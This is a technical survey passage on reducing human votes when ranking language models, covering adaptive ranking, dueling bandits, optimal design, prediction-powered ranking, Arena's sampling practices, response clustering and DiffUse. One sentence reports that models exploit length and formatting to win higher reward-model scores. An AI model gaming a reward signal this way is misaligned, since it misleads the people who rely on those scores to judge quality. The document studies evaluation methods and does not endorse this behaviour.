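A fixed random design needs about $n\log n/(\tau_k-\tau_{k+1})^2$ comparisons because it gives every item as many votes as it takes to separate the two items on either side of the boundary. The adaptive procedure gives fewer votes to items farther from the boundary.

For ten items whose average win rates are five percentage points apart, finding the top three takes about 1,150 comparisons with the adaptive procedure and 4,000 with the fixed design, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. If $n$ items are spaced about $1/n$ apart, the adaptive procedure's advantage grows roughly in proportion to $n$. The advantage disappears if all the top items are equally good and all the others are equally bad.

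Adaptive sampling also saves no comparisons when the goal is to rank all ten evenly spaced items. Each item has a neighbour five points away, so each needs $1/0.05^2 = 400$ units, and the total is again 4,000. Adaptive sampling reduces the comparisons needed for a full ranking only when some gaps are much wider than others.

Heckel and colleagues proved that assuming the Bradley–Terry model can reduce the number of comparisons by at most a logarithmic factor, as long as no win probability is close to 0 or 1. The assumption can also lead to errors. In simulations with ten items, they replaced some of the Bradley–Terry win probabilities with random ones, and two procedures that depend on the model's structure began to pick the wrong winner. When results are nearly certain, however, sorting finds the best item in about $n\log n$ comparisons, while the active procedure takes about $n^2\log n$.

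The constants in $\alpha_t$ make the procedure very cautious. With ten items and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, separating two win rates ten points apart takes about 18,800 rounds. Heckel and colleagues found their own constants too conservative and used smaller ones in simulations. With the smaller constants, the same separation takes about 760 rounds.

Sato (2025), in *Interestingness First Classifiers*, found no benefit from active ranking in practice. He had a language model judge which of two dataset features would make the more interesting prediction rule, and he estimated each feature's average win rate from between 8 and 256 comparisons. Active ranking was about as accurate as choosing pairs at random and counting wins. It was also harder to run in parallel, because later comparisons depend on earlier results.

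Sato's test was small, with only five and seven items. With Heckel and colleagues' theoretical constants, $4\alpha_t$ is still above 1.7 after 256 comparisons among five items, when each item has had about 51 rounds. Two win rates can't differ by more than 1, so no item could have dropped out. The procedure would have amounted to plain counting, making Sato's result unavoidable. The result is a good reason not to use active ranking on a small budget, but it doesn't show how active ranking performs with thousands of votes.

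### Looking only for the best item

An evaluator often only needs to know which of several models to release. Finding that model through pairwise comparisons is a *dueling bandit* problem. It is a variant of the bandit problem, in which a gambler must choose between slot machines with unknown payouts, but each play compares two options and reveals only which one won. Most dueling bandit algorithms look for a *Condorcet winner*, the term in voting theory for an item that beats every other item more than half the time.

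The Relative Minimum Empirical Divergence (RMED) algorithm uses the votes so far to compute how plausible it is that each item is the Condorcet winner. It draws one item according to those plausibilities and pairs it with the opponent most likely to beat it. An item that has clearly lost to one opponent can't be the Condorcet winner, so it needs no further votes. The number of votes needed therefore grows roughly with the number of items, not the number of pairs.

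The broadest test on human judgements of text is *Active Evaluation*, in which Mohankumar and Khapra ran 13 dueling bandit algorithms on 13 datasets. The datasets covered machine translation, grammar correction, paraphrasing, summarization and turning data into text, with 7 to 28 systems in each. They ran every algorithm 200 times and recorded how many votes were needed before at least 190 runs named the right winner. RMED did best, needing on average 80% fewer votes than uniform sampling, which gives every pair the same number.

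| Dataset | Systems | Votes with uniform sampling | Votes with RMED | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaBank (paraphrases) | 28 | 825,211 | 24,132 | 97% |
| Romanian–English translation, 2016 | 7 | 24,647 | 5,113 | 79% |
| Finnish–English translation, 2015 | 14 | 2,837 | 1,707 | 40% |

The number of votes needed depended heavily on the algorithm. Interleaved Filtering, which tests the current favourite against all remaining systems, needed more votes than uniform sampling on 12 of the 13 datasets. Beat the Mean needed 10,175 votes on ParaBank, less than half as many as RMED, but more than a million on three other datasets.

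These savings apply only to finding the top system. RMED achieves them by collecting few votes on systems that have already lost, so its votes are little help in telling whether a weak system is ninth or twelfth. All 13 datasets had a Condorcet winner, a system that beats every other one head to head, which is not guaranteed when judgements form cycles. The systems date from the mid-2010s to about 2020, and today's leading models may be much closer in quality.

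The experiment also replayed stored judgements. ParaBank contains only 151,148 of them, so a run of 825,211 votes must have reused many. Mohankumar and Khapra knew the right winner, so they could see when the runs had settled on it. A real evaluator doesn't know the winner and needs a stopping rule, which may require more votes.

Running comparisons in parallel caused fewer problems here than Sato's experience suggests. Mohankumar and Khapra delayed the results, as happens when several raters work at once, and the best algorithms still needed about as many votes as before. On a German–English dataset where RMED normally needed 864 votes, the standard deviation of the total across delays was only 64.

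### Asking about the most informative pairs

The methods so far get information about an item only from comparisons that involve it or its opponents. *Optimal design* can also use what an evaluator knows about the items before any vote. *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues, 2024) represents each item $i$ by an *embedding* $x_i$, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It assumes the item's score is a weighted sum of those numbers, $x_i^{\top}\theta$, with the same unknown weights $\theta$ for every item. Because the weights are shared, a vote on one pair also provides information about items that nobody has compared.

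Let $\pi_{ij}$ be the share of votes that go to the pair $i$ and $j$. A *D-optimal* design chooses these shares to maximize the determinant of

$$V = \sum_{i<j}\pi_{ij}\,(x_i-x_j)(x_i-x_j)^{\top}.$$

A larger determinant means a smaller region of plausible values for $\theta$ after the votes are collected. If each item had its own number instead of an embedding, $V$ would be a scaled version of the comparison graph's Laplacian. Ignoring the Laplacian's zero eigenvalue, the best design would then spread comparisons evenly over all pairs. Any reduction in comparisons relative to that even spread therefore comes from the embeddings, and depends on whether they capture what raters care about.

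Finding the best shares is a large computation, particularly if raters rank several items at a time. A hundred items can form about 17 trillion groups of ten. The *Frank–Wolfe method* solves the problem in small steps. It starts with some distribution of votes and finds the pair with the largest value of

$$(x_i-x_j)^{\top}V^{-1}(x_i-x_j),$$

which is the pair whose difference in score the current design would measure worst. It then shifts some of the votes to that pair and repeats. Thekumparampil and colleagues made this affordable by checking only a random sample of the candidates at each step.

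With simulated votes on three question-answering datasets, their design ranked answers more accurately than random sampling. It also beat two methods that clustered the candidate comparisons and chose typical ones. The simulated votes exactly followed the model the design assumes, which gave it an advantage, but the design also beat random sampling on two datasets with existing relevance rankings.

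This design is complete before the first vote, so it can't respond to the results. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that it also wastes votes because it tries to measure every difference precisely, while ranking two items requires only knowing which is better. Suppose the estimated log-odds for one pair are 2.0, give or take 1.0, and for another pair 0.1, give or take 0.3. A rule that looks for the widest interval would ask about the pair at 2.0, although its winner is already clear. Zhao and Jun instead choose the pair with the largest value of

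$$\text{half-width of the interval} - |\text{estimated log-odds}|.$$

This gives $-1.0$ for the pair at 2.0 and $0.2$ for the pair at 0.1, so the next vote goes to the close pair.

When only a few pairs are close, Zhao and Jun's rule can need far fewer votes than a rule that reduces all the intervals evenly. Suppose there are 100 unrelated pairs, 99 with log-odds of 1 and one with log-odds of 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the even rule needs $100/0.1^2 = 10{,}000$ votes, while Zhao and Jun's rule needs about $100 + 1/0.1^2 = 200$.

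The test of the rule used stored human preferences from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses, in batches of 50 votes. It was meant to train a *reward model*, which predicts which response people will prefer, not to rank AI systems. The rule led to more accurate predictions than five alternatives. D-optimal design did well early and then stalled, while the method of always choosing the pair with the closest estimated scores started slowly and caught up.

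A rule that selects close pairs can also use up all the votes on a difference that doesn't matter. If two items are equal, no number of votes will separate them, so an evaluator should decide beforehand which preference margin is too small to pursue.

Choosing pairs by their results also makes the final estimates harder to trust. If one side of a pair takes a clear lead by luck, the pair stops getting votes, so the error isn't corrected. The confidence formula that Zhao and Jun use is valid only if the choice of pairs doesn't depend on earlier votes. Their procedure with a full guarantee therefore ends by collecting fresh votes on all the pairs it chose in its main rounds and calculating the final scores from those votes alone. This last step takes about as many votes as the main rounds did.

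### Letting automatic scores settle the easy comparisons

An evaluator can save more human votes by letting a program judge the comparisons it handles reliably. Mohankumar and Khapra trained a language model, Electra, to predict which of two texts a person would prefer. To measure its uncertainty, they ran it 20 times on each pair, each time with random parts of the network switched off. They used a human vote when the runs gave confident but conflicting answers, and the model's prediction otherwise. Before collecting any human votes, they also eliminated systems that would beat too few rivals even under optimistic estimates of their chances.

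Combined with RMED, the two steps reduced the number of human votes by a further 89.5% on average. ParaBank went from 24,132 votes to 2,247, and the data-to-text dataset went from 3,753 to 40. The average excludes summarization, because every automatic score tested on it did worse than chance. The vote totals don't include the human judgements used to train Electra, about 180,000 for ParaBank and 650,000 for the translation datasets.

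A poor automatic score can increase the number of human votes needed. When Mohankumar and Khapra added predictions from BLEU, an older measure that counts overlapping word sequences, some datasets needed more votes than with RMED alone, because people had to outvote BLEU's mistakes. Wrong predictions made with high confidence are more dangerous, since nobody checks the comparisons they settle. The researchers recommend testing the score on a few human judgements first and not using it if it does little better than chance.

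Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models*, correct the program's mistakes instead of trusting it when it is confident. A model judges a large number of comparisons, and people judge a small random sample of them. For each item, let $g_N$ be its win rate according to the model on the comparisons that only the model judged. On the shared sample, let $g_n$ be its win rate according to the model and $h_n$ its win rate according to people. The estimate is

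$$\hat\tau = \lambda g_N + (h_n - \lambda g_n),$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the model gets. Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and the model gives an item a win rate of 70% on the large set. On the shared sample, the model gives it 68% and people give it 58%. The model has overrated the item by ten points, so the corrected estimate is 60%.

If the model usually agrees with people, the difference between their verdicts varies less than the human votes do, so a small sample is enough to estimate the correction. If the model is useless, setting $\lambda$ to zero leaves only the human votes. The sample must be random, because if people judged only the comparisons the model was unsure about, the correction would reflect the model's mistakes on those comparisons and not its mistakes overall.

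Chatzi and colleagues then give each item a range of possible ranks. If two of twelve models are reliably better than a given model and seven are reliably worse, its rank is between 3 and 5. The evaluator chooses the probability, such as 95%, that every range contains its item's true rank. This guarantee requires enough data, and prompts and preferences that don't shift over time.

The test covered twelve models from Chatbot Arena and used a ranking from 6,336 human votes as the reference. When GPT-4 judged alone, the most likely rank was wrong for seven of the twelve models, including the top two. Adding 990 human votes reduced the number of wrong ranks to three. The rank ranges were narrower when GPT-4 judged alone, so its ranking looked more certain but was less accurate. Combining the 990 human votes with judgments from GPT-4 or Claude 3, but not the weaker GPT-3.5, also gave a better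 balance of narrow ranges and agreement with the reference than the human votes alone.

### How Arena distributes its votes

Arena chooses which two models answer each visitor, though it can't choose the prompts or raters. In 2024, Chiang and colleagues proposed an adaptive rule for choosing the pair. As Singh and colleagues describe it, the rule favours pairs with few votes or highly variable results, to reduce uncertainty in the ranking quickly.

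Favouring such pairs makes sense because each additional vote on a pair helps less than the one before. If single votes have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the win rate estimated from $m$ votes has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt m$, and one more vote reduces it by about $\sigma/(2m^{3/2})$. A vote on a pair with 100 votes therefore reduces the standard error about 32 times as much as a vote on an equally variable pair with 1,000.

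Singh and colleagues argue that Arena didn't follow this rule in practice. Several of them work at Cohere, which had submitted models to the leaderboard, and they began investigating after one of those models seemed to get few votes. They asked Arena about it in November 2024, and the next month Arena published a policy promising a consistent sampling rate across models. Singh and colleagues believe their questions partly prompted the policy.

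They then collected about 5,800 of the site's comparisons between January and March 2025 and calculated the share of each day's comparisons that included each model. The highest daily share any one model reached was 34% for Google and OpenAI, 22% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and only 3.3% for Reka, a smaller developer.

The gap is too large to be only noise, but a peak daily share exaggerates it. There were only about 65 comparisons a day if they were spread evenly over the three months, and a developer with many models has more chances of an unusually high day. Under the 2024 rule, a newly added model should get many votes until its score settles, so unequal shares conflict less clearly with that rule than with the promise of a consistent rate. Checking whether Arena followed the rule would require comparing each model's share with the uncertainty of its score on the same day.

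Extra votes for popular models don't by themselves distort Bradley–Terry scores. A model that gets a tenth as many votes has a margin of error about three times as wide. Singh and colleagues are more concerned that developers can collect the prompts sent to their models and train on them. When they raised the share of Arena data in one model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate against a fixed opponent on a set of Arena prompts, as judged by a language model, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its score on a general knowledge test didn't improve.

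Retiring models can distort the ranking more directly, because a retired model keeps a score based on the prompts people wrote while it was active. Arena's policy allowed it to retire a model after 3,000 votes if newer or better-value models had overtaken it. Singh and colleagues found that the sampling rate had fallen to nearly zero for 205 of 243 public models, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired.

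In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, model A beats model B 90% of the time on one type of task but only 20% on a second type. If B is retired before visitors turn to the second type, it never gets the votes that would raise its score. They conclude that retiring models while the mix of prompts is changing makes the ranking unreliable.

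## Grouping similar responses and comparing representatives

Sparse and adaptive sampling reduce the number of votes needed to rank a fixed list of items. Many responses to the same prompt are similar, so an evaluator can also shorten the list by grouping similar responses into clusters and having people compare one representative of each. This can remove more than 98% of the comparisons, but it only works if similar responses deserve similar verdicts.

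### From embeddings to a ranking

The procedure has five steps:

1. A language model turns each response into an embedding. The usual measure of closeness is *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.
2. A clustering algorithm groups the embeddings.
3. The evaluator picks the response nearest the centre of each cluster, where the centre is the average of its members' embeddings.
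4. Raters compare these representatives, and the evaluator fits a score to each, for example with the Bradley–Terry model.
5. Every other response takes the score of its representative.

The most common clustering algorithm is *k-means*, for which the evaluator chooses the number of clusters, $k$, in advance. The algorithm starts with $k$ provisional centres, assigns each response to the nearest one, and moves each centre to the average of the responses assigned to it. It repeats the last two steps until no response changes cluster. The result can depend on the starting centres, so evaluators commonly run the algorithm several times and keep the run with the tightest clusters.

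*Hierarchical clustering* starts with each response in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. The evaluator can stop it at a chosen number of clusters or a chosen distance. *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025) uses it to group matching facts from several answers. In the worst case, the algorithm's running time grows with the cube of the number of texts, which hardly matters for a few dozen responses.

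The distance limit determines how many comparisons clustering saves and how likely it is to group answers that differ in meaning. *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)* (2026) uses embeddings to measure how far a model's answers to one question disagree. It got its best results with a radius so narrow that only near-identical answers counted as similar. With a wider radius, answers that differed in meaning also got high similarity scores. But a narrow limit produces many small clusters. If 64 responses form 32 clusters of two, comparing every pair of representatives still takes 496 comparisons.

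### What eight clusters save

Suppose instead that the 64 responses fall into eight clusters of eight. Comparing every pair of responses would take $64\cdot 63/2 = 2{,}016$ comparisons, while comparing every pair of the eight representatives would take only $8\cdot 7/2 = 28$. If the evaluator also has people compare every pair within each cluster, that adds 28 comparisons per cluster, or 224, for a total of 252.

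| Pairs that raters compare | Number of pairs | Share of all pairs | Responses that get votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,016 | 100% | 64 |
| Representatives only | 28 | 1.4% | 8 |
| Representatives, and all pairs inside each cluster | 252 | 12.5% | 64 |

Comparing only the representatives leaves 56 responses with no votes. The ranking then has eight places with eight responses tied in each, and the votes provide no way to break the ties. Of the two designs that use fewer comparisons, only the one with 252 pairs gives every response its own score.

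That design reduces the number of votes by less than it reduces the number of pairs, because responses inside a cluster are likely to be closely matched. Suppose the better response wins 55% of votes inside a cluster and 60% across clusters. By the binomial rule, each pair inside a cluster needs about 1,050 votes, and each pair across clusters needs about 263. Testing all 2,016 pairs would take about 706,000 votes, and testing only the design's 252 pairs would take about 243,000. The evaluator avoids 87.5% of the pairs but only about two thirds of the votes.

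The scores are also less precise across clusters, as in any design with few links between groups. The estimated difference between two ordinary members of different clusters has three times the variance it would have if the same number of votes were spread evenly. Using a different member to represent the cluster in each comparison with another cluster reduces this variance.

### Choosing a few responses for training data

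Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *TaP*, used clustering to build a large Chinese preference dataset. They had 65 language models answer each of 27,715 prompts that GPT-4 wrote, which gave 2,080 possible pairs per prompt. They computed each embedding by averaging Qwen2-7B's final layer over the response, sorted the 65 responses into five clusters with k-means, and kept one response from each cluster. This left 10 pairs per prompt and reduced the total from about 58 million pairs to about 277,000, which language models judged instead of people.

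Jin and colleagues were selecting responses to train models, so they could discard the other 60. They never applied a representative's verdict to the rest of its cluster, so their results don't show whether such verdicts would have been right. They usually took the response nearest the centre of each cluster, but in the cluster containing GPT-4's response they took that one instead, to make sure every prompt had at least one good answer. An evaluator who compares only the most central responses could also miss the best one, because an exceptionally good answer is unusual almost by definition and may lie far from the centre of its cluster.

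Jinnai and Honda (2024), in *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, select responses without forming clusters. Their method, AEPO, looks for responses that are typical of the whole set but different from each other. Let $u(y,y')$ be the cosine similarity of two responses and $c(y)$ the average similarity of $y$ to all the others. When the budget allows two responses for each prompt, AEPO picks the pair with the largest value of

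$$c(y_1) + c(y_2) - \lambda\, u(y_1,y_2),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the penalty for choosing two that are alike. Suppose A and B are near-duplicates with a similarity of 0.95, and each has an average similarity of 0.80 to the rest. C has an average of 0.70 and a similarity of 0.60 to A. With $\lambda = 0$, the score is 1.60 for A and B and 1.50 for A and C, so AEPO takes the near-duplicates. With $\lambda = 1$, the scores are 0.65 and 0.90, and it takes A and C.

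Jinnai and Honda generated up to 128 responses per prompt, selected two, and trained a model on the preferences between them. They measured how often the trained model's answers beat those of the same model before training. They used three datasets. AlpacaFarm contains general instructions, and the other two come from Anthropic's data on harmless and helpful answers.

| Responses labelled for each prompt | AlpacaFarm | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
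|---|---|---|---|
| Two at random | 57.1% | 68.3% | 61.5% |
| Two by AEPO, with $\lambda = 1$ | 60.3% | 71.6% | 62.1% |
| All 128 | 67.3% | 72.4% | 64.9% |

Labelling all 128 responses takes 64 times as many labels as AEPO. AEPO achieved about four fifths of full labelling's improvement over random choice on harmlessness, but only about a third on AlpacaFarm and about a sixth on helpfulness. For helpfulness, labelling eight random responses for a quarter of the prompts worked better on the same budget, giving 63.0%.

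Choosing typical responses with no penalty for similarity gave a 55.3% win rate on AlpacaFarm, worse than choosing at random, probably because two near-identical responses teach a model little about what people prefer. This result has limited relevance to ranking because the win rates measure the value of training data, not the accuracy of a ranking. The experiments also used reward models instead of people, both to label the data and to judge the final win rates.

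### Grouping by predicted quality

Grouping responses by meaning can put responses of different quality together and separate equally good ones. An evaluator with an automatic estimate of quality can group by that instead. Park, Chung and Jang (2025) did this in *EZ-Sort* for images that people had to put in order, such as faces by age. They used CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text. GPT-4 wrote pairs of contrasting descriptions, such as a child's face and a teenager's, and CLIP assigned each image to the description that fitted better. Repeating this with finer descriptions gave a rough order, which they merged into three to five groups.

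Each image then got a starting rating based on its group and CLIP's confidence. Finally, a merge sort ranked the images, using the current ratings for comparisons that looked easy and human judgments for the rest.

| Images of faces | All pairs | Human comparisons with plain sorting | Human comparisons with EZ-Sort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 435 | 126 | 89 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 240 | 142 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 582 | 467 |

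Park and colleagues report 90.5% fewer human comparisons for 100 images, but nearly all of that reduction comes from sorting. Plain sorting alone avoids 4,368 comparisons, and the groups and automatic verdicts avoid another 115. The paper also reports that people decided only 31% of the comparisons for 100 images, which is hard to reconcile with 467 human comparisons out of fewer than 600.

Three experts also used each method on 30 images from each of three datasets. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement on the quality of retinal photographs rose from 0.89 with plain sorting to 0.94 with EZ-Sort, but their agreement on the dates of historical images fell from 0.78 to 0.73. Higher agreement with EZ-Sort is partly automatic, because the program settles many of the same comparisons the same way for every expert. A wrong guess made with high confidence would therefore raise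 agreement while making the ranking worse.

For AI responses, this approach needs a program that can predict which answers people will prefer, and that prediction has the same risks as any other automatic score. The visible signs of age in a face are also easier to describe in a prompt than the qualities that make one essay better than another.

### Groups that the votes cannot separate

*Bayesian Rank-Clustering* (Pearce and Erosheva, 2025) forms groups after the vote, putting items together when the votes can't reliably order them, regardless of their content. An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit almost always gives two items different scores, even if the difference is far smaller than the error. The paper instead uses a prior (probabilities set before seeing the votes) that allows exact ties. The prior divides the items into groups at random, then draws one score for each group. Combining it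 with the votes gives the probability of every possible grouping, and so the probability that any two items share a rank.

They applied the model to 1,230 games among the 30 National Basketball Association teams in the 2023–24 season. The teams most likely formed between six and nine groups, with four teams sharing first place and six sharing last. By contrast, in a sample of 1,000 ballots from the 2021 Minneapolis mayoral election, the winner was alone in first place.

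This kind of grouping doesn't reduce the number of votes needed, because it takes votes as input. It's useful for reporting a ranking without implying an order that the data don't support. A shared rank can mean that two items are equally good or that too few people have compared them, and Pearce and Erosheva allow for both. The number of groups also depends partly on the prior, which they set to favour few groups in the basketball example.

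### Whether similar responses deserve similar verdicts

Passing on a representative's score is only as accurate as the clusters are uniform in quality. Suppose the votes measure each representative perfectly, and that representatives are on average neither better nor worse than other members. Let $\sigma_b^2$ be the variance of quality between clusters and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance within them. The correlation between the scores that the other members receive and their true scores is then

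$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2},$$

the share of the variation in quality that lies between clusters. If the clusters capture half of the variation, the correlation is 0.5, and more votes on the representatives can't raise it.

A small detail can make this share low. One wrong digit in a dose makes a medical answer dangerous, and a missing "not" reverses its advice, but either change leaves nearly all the words the same. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested how embeddings treat such changes. For the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", people rated "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" as almost identical in meaning. Eight of nine embedding models placed the first headline closer to its own negation than to this paraphrase, and the ninth rated the two as equally close.

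The same thing happened across a standard collection of sentence pairs. Among pairs that people had rated as roughly equivalent, a sentence was closer to its negation than to its partner in 52% of cases, averaged over the models. Even among the highest-rated pairs, the negation was closer in 23% of cases. Cao reduced the problem by giving more weight to the parts of an embedding that respond to negation, but this helps only if the evaluator knows in advance that negation matters.

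Numbers cause similar trouble. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that were identical except for a number. One question asked who owns over 15% of a company, and the answers gave stakes of 20% and 5%. The researchers checked whether the right answer had the closer embedding to the question. Across thirteen models, it did 54% of the time on average, when guessing would give 50%. The best result for any model and number format was 74%, for numbers such as 0.8, but with four-digit numbers the models were at chance. The test shows that closeness to the question is a poor guide to which answer is correct, though it doesn't directly measure how close the two answers are to each other.

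*The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) found much the same for factual errors that language models had made themselves. Sinha used embeddings to measure how similar each answer was to the documents it should have relied on, then looked for a threshold that would flag the errors. On a set of ChatGPT answers, a threshold that caught about 94% of the errors also flagged every correct answer. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model given the same material, caught 67% of the errors and wrongly flagged only 7% of the correct answers. With a threshold set to catch the same share of errors, the similarity method still flagged about 78% of the correct answers. The method did work when the wrong answers were ones Sinha had swapped in from different questions. Embeddings can therefore separate off-topic answers from good ones, but not answers that are on topic and subtly false.

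These tests concern meaning and accuracy, but *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) compared embeddings with human votes. Participants on public discussion platforms had written opinions and then voted on or rated other statements. For pairs of statements that a participant had judged differently, the paper tested whether the preferred one was closer in embedding space to the participant's own text. With four embedding models, it was closer 58% to 65% of the time, so closeness predicts preference a little better than chance.

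Much of that small advantage seems to come from people with similar views using similar words. Blair and colleagues had GPT-4o write 875 test cases, each pairing a statement that kept a participant's wording but reversed the opinion with one that kept the opinion in new words. The four models chose the statement that kept the opinion only 6% to 48% of the time. In one case, a statement that changed "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place" had a similarity of 0.87 to the original, while a statement that agreed with the original scored 0.82. Natural responses rarely mirror each other this closely, so 58% to 65% is the fairer estimate for ordinary use. Both ranges concern opinions, not answers by AI systems.

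The best evidence on AI answers concerns how similar people find them, not which they prefer. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had people rate how alike the responses in 90 pairs were in meaning and in form. Embedding similarity correlated at 0.42 with the ratings for meaning and at 0.14, not significantly different from zero, with those for form. Matching the responses sentence by sentence, with the same embedding model, raised the correlation for meaning to 0.61.

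Ignoring form matters because votes can depend on it. Qiu and colleagues found that embedding similarity was almost unrelated to whether two responses had similar lengths or both used headings. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists length and formatting among the features that models exploit to get higher scores from reward models. A cluster can therefore contain a short paragraph and a long list with headings that raters would score very differently.

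Huang and colleagues also provide the main evidence for clustering. They measured similarity by a language model's *hidden states*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a text. Samples with the same human label, preferred or rejected, had more similar hidden states than samples with different labels, and the gap grew in deeper layers. More similar samples also tended to have closer reward-model scores. Jin and colleagues took their embeddings from a final layer, so these may capture more about quality than ordinary text embeddings do. But each sample in Huang and colleagues' study combined a prompt with a response, while clustering requires similar responses to the same prompt to be similar in quality. The relation also holds only on average, so a response with one wrong digit may still have hidden states close to those of a correct one.

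An evaluator can avoid embeddings by having a language model form the groups. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) instructs the model to group two answers only if each implies the other, ignoring expressions of doubt. If the question is what the capital of France is, "Paris" and "I guess Paris" go together, and "Berlin" gets its own group. This rule suits short factual answers. Two long essays almost never imply each other completely, so applying the rule strictly would put nearly every essay in its own group and save almost no comparisons.

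### Checking the clusters with a few votes

Similar responses may still differ in quality, so the evaluator should test the clusters by having raters compare representatives with other members of their clusters. The representatives' overall win rate isn't enough to judge the clusters, because it can be about 50% even when half of the members are much better than their representatives and half are much worse.

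Repeated votes on the same pair avoid this problem. If one response is preferred with margin $\delta$, two independent raters agree with probability

$$\left(\tfrac12+\delta\right)^2+\left(\tfrac12-\delta\right)^2 = \tfrac12 + 2\delta^2.$$

Differences in either direction raise the agreement, so they can't cancel out. In the example with 64 responses, five raters could compare each of the 56 other members with its representative, which takes 280 votes. If the members of every cluster were equally good, two raters would agree on 50% of these pairs, with a standard error of about two percentage points. An agreement of 58% would imply $\delta^2 = 0.04$, or a typical preference of about 70%. The evaluator can then calculate the same figure for pairs of representatives. If it is no higher for those pairs, the clusters contain no information about quality, and there is no point in giving a representative's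 score to the rest of its cluster.

The evaluator can use the same votes to find individual members that don't belong, by flagging any member that wins or loses all five of its comparisons. An equally good member has about a 6% chance of being flagged, so three or four of the 56 would be false alarms. A member that loses 90% of votes has a 59% chance of being flagged, and one that loses 95% has a 77% chance. Checking only one member per cluster would take fewer comparisons, but if one response in a cluster of eight were faulty, the check would miss it six times out of seven.

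Another 30 votes on each flagged member are usually enough to confirm an 80% preference. With three or four false alarms, the whole check takes about 400 votes, compared with nearly 7,400 to test the 28 pairs of representatives for a 60% preference. The check will miss any fault that raters overlook, such as a harmful detail in an otherwise ordinary answer. When it confirms a difference, the evaluator can take that response out of its cluster and rank it separately. If many members of a cluster fail, it's better to split the cluster or compare all its members directly.

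## Selecting the prompts on which people compare two models

When only two models are left to compare, an evaluator can save votes by choosing which prompts people see, since there are no pairs of models to skip. The models can easily answer a thousand prompts, but people may have time to judge only a hundred pairs of answers. Choosing those prompts at random gives an unbiased estimate of how often each model wins, but it uses many votes on prompts where the two answers are nearly the same. Prompts with twice the preference margin would need only a quarter as many votes to show which model people prefer.

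### Clustering the differences between answers

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Label-Efficient Model Selection for Text Generation*, look for such prompts without using any votes. Their method, DiffUse, applies clustering to the differences between two models' answers:

1. Both models answer every prompt in the test set.
2. A small language model turns each answer into an embedding.
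3. For each prompt, the evaluator subtracts one model's embedding from the other's. The resulting *difference vector* is short when the answers are alike and long when they are not.
4. Hierarchical clustering divides the difference vectors into as many clusters as there are judgements to spend.
5. From each cluster, the evaluator takes the prompt nearest the centre, and a rater says which model answered it better. The model with more wins is the estimated winner.

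The evaluator rarely knows in advance how many judgements are enough, so DiffUse also has a version that stops by itself. It starts with five clusters. After each round, it assumes that the leading model would win exactly half of the whole test set and that the judged prompts are a random sample, then calculates the probability that the model would win at least as many of them as it did. If a model has won 8 of 10 prompts from a set of 500, this probability is about 5%. The procedure stops once the probability falls below the evaluator's chosen risk threshold. Otherwise, it splits one cluster in two, asks for a judgement on a new prompt from each half, and drops the old judgement from the count, so each split requires two new judgements but adds only one to the total.

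The threshold is only a rough guide to the risk of choosing the wrong model, because DiffUse doesn't choose prompts at random and because checking after every split makes it more likely to stop on a lucky lead. A loose threshold also allows very early stops. At 20%, four wins out of the first five prompts are enough. If the better model wins 60% of prompts and the five are a random sample, the better model has a 34% chance of winning at least four and the worse model has a 9% chance, so about one in five of these early stops would choose the wrong model.

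### What DiffUse saved

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested DiffUse on stored answers from 37 models, which form 666 pairs. The answers covered four question-answering scenarios and two summarization scenarios. The researchers did ten runs for every pair at every budget from 5 to 200 judgements, and each run treated 800 of a scenario's 1,000 prompts as the full test set. They used an automatic score instead of human votes. The score measured similarity to a reference answer written by a person, and the answer with the higher score counted as preferred.

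DiffUse generally found the winner more often than random selection with the same number of judgements. The researchers also ran the self-stopping version with a threshold of 20% and a limit of 200 judgements:

| Scenario | Judgements, random | Judgements, DiffUse | Saving | Right winner, random / DiffUse | Wrong winner, random / DiffUse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA | 119 | 29 | 76% | 43% / 90% | 0.7% / 4.2% |
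| NaturalQuestions, with source text | 161 | 85 | 47% | 22% / 63% | 0.2% / 0.9% |
| QuAC | 129 | 87 | 33% | 36% / 58% | 4.4% / 7.8% |
| CNN/DailyMail | 22 | 16 | 29% | 80% / 87% | 16.8% / 12.0% |
| XSum | 59 | 44 | 25% | 72% / 79% | 6.1% / 6.9% |
| NaturalQuestions, without source text | 192 | 189 | 1% | 4% / 6% | 0.1% / 0.2% |

In the remaining runs, the procedure reached the limit without picking a winner. The claimed saving of up to 75% comes from NarrativeQA, while the average over the six scenarios is about 35%. In five of the six, DiffUse picked the wrong winner more often than random selection did, but it also picked a winner far more often. Its wrong picks were mostly between closely matched models.

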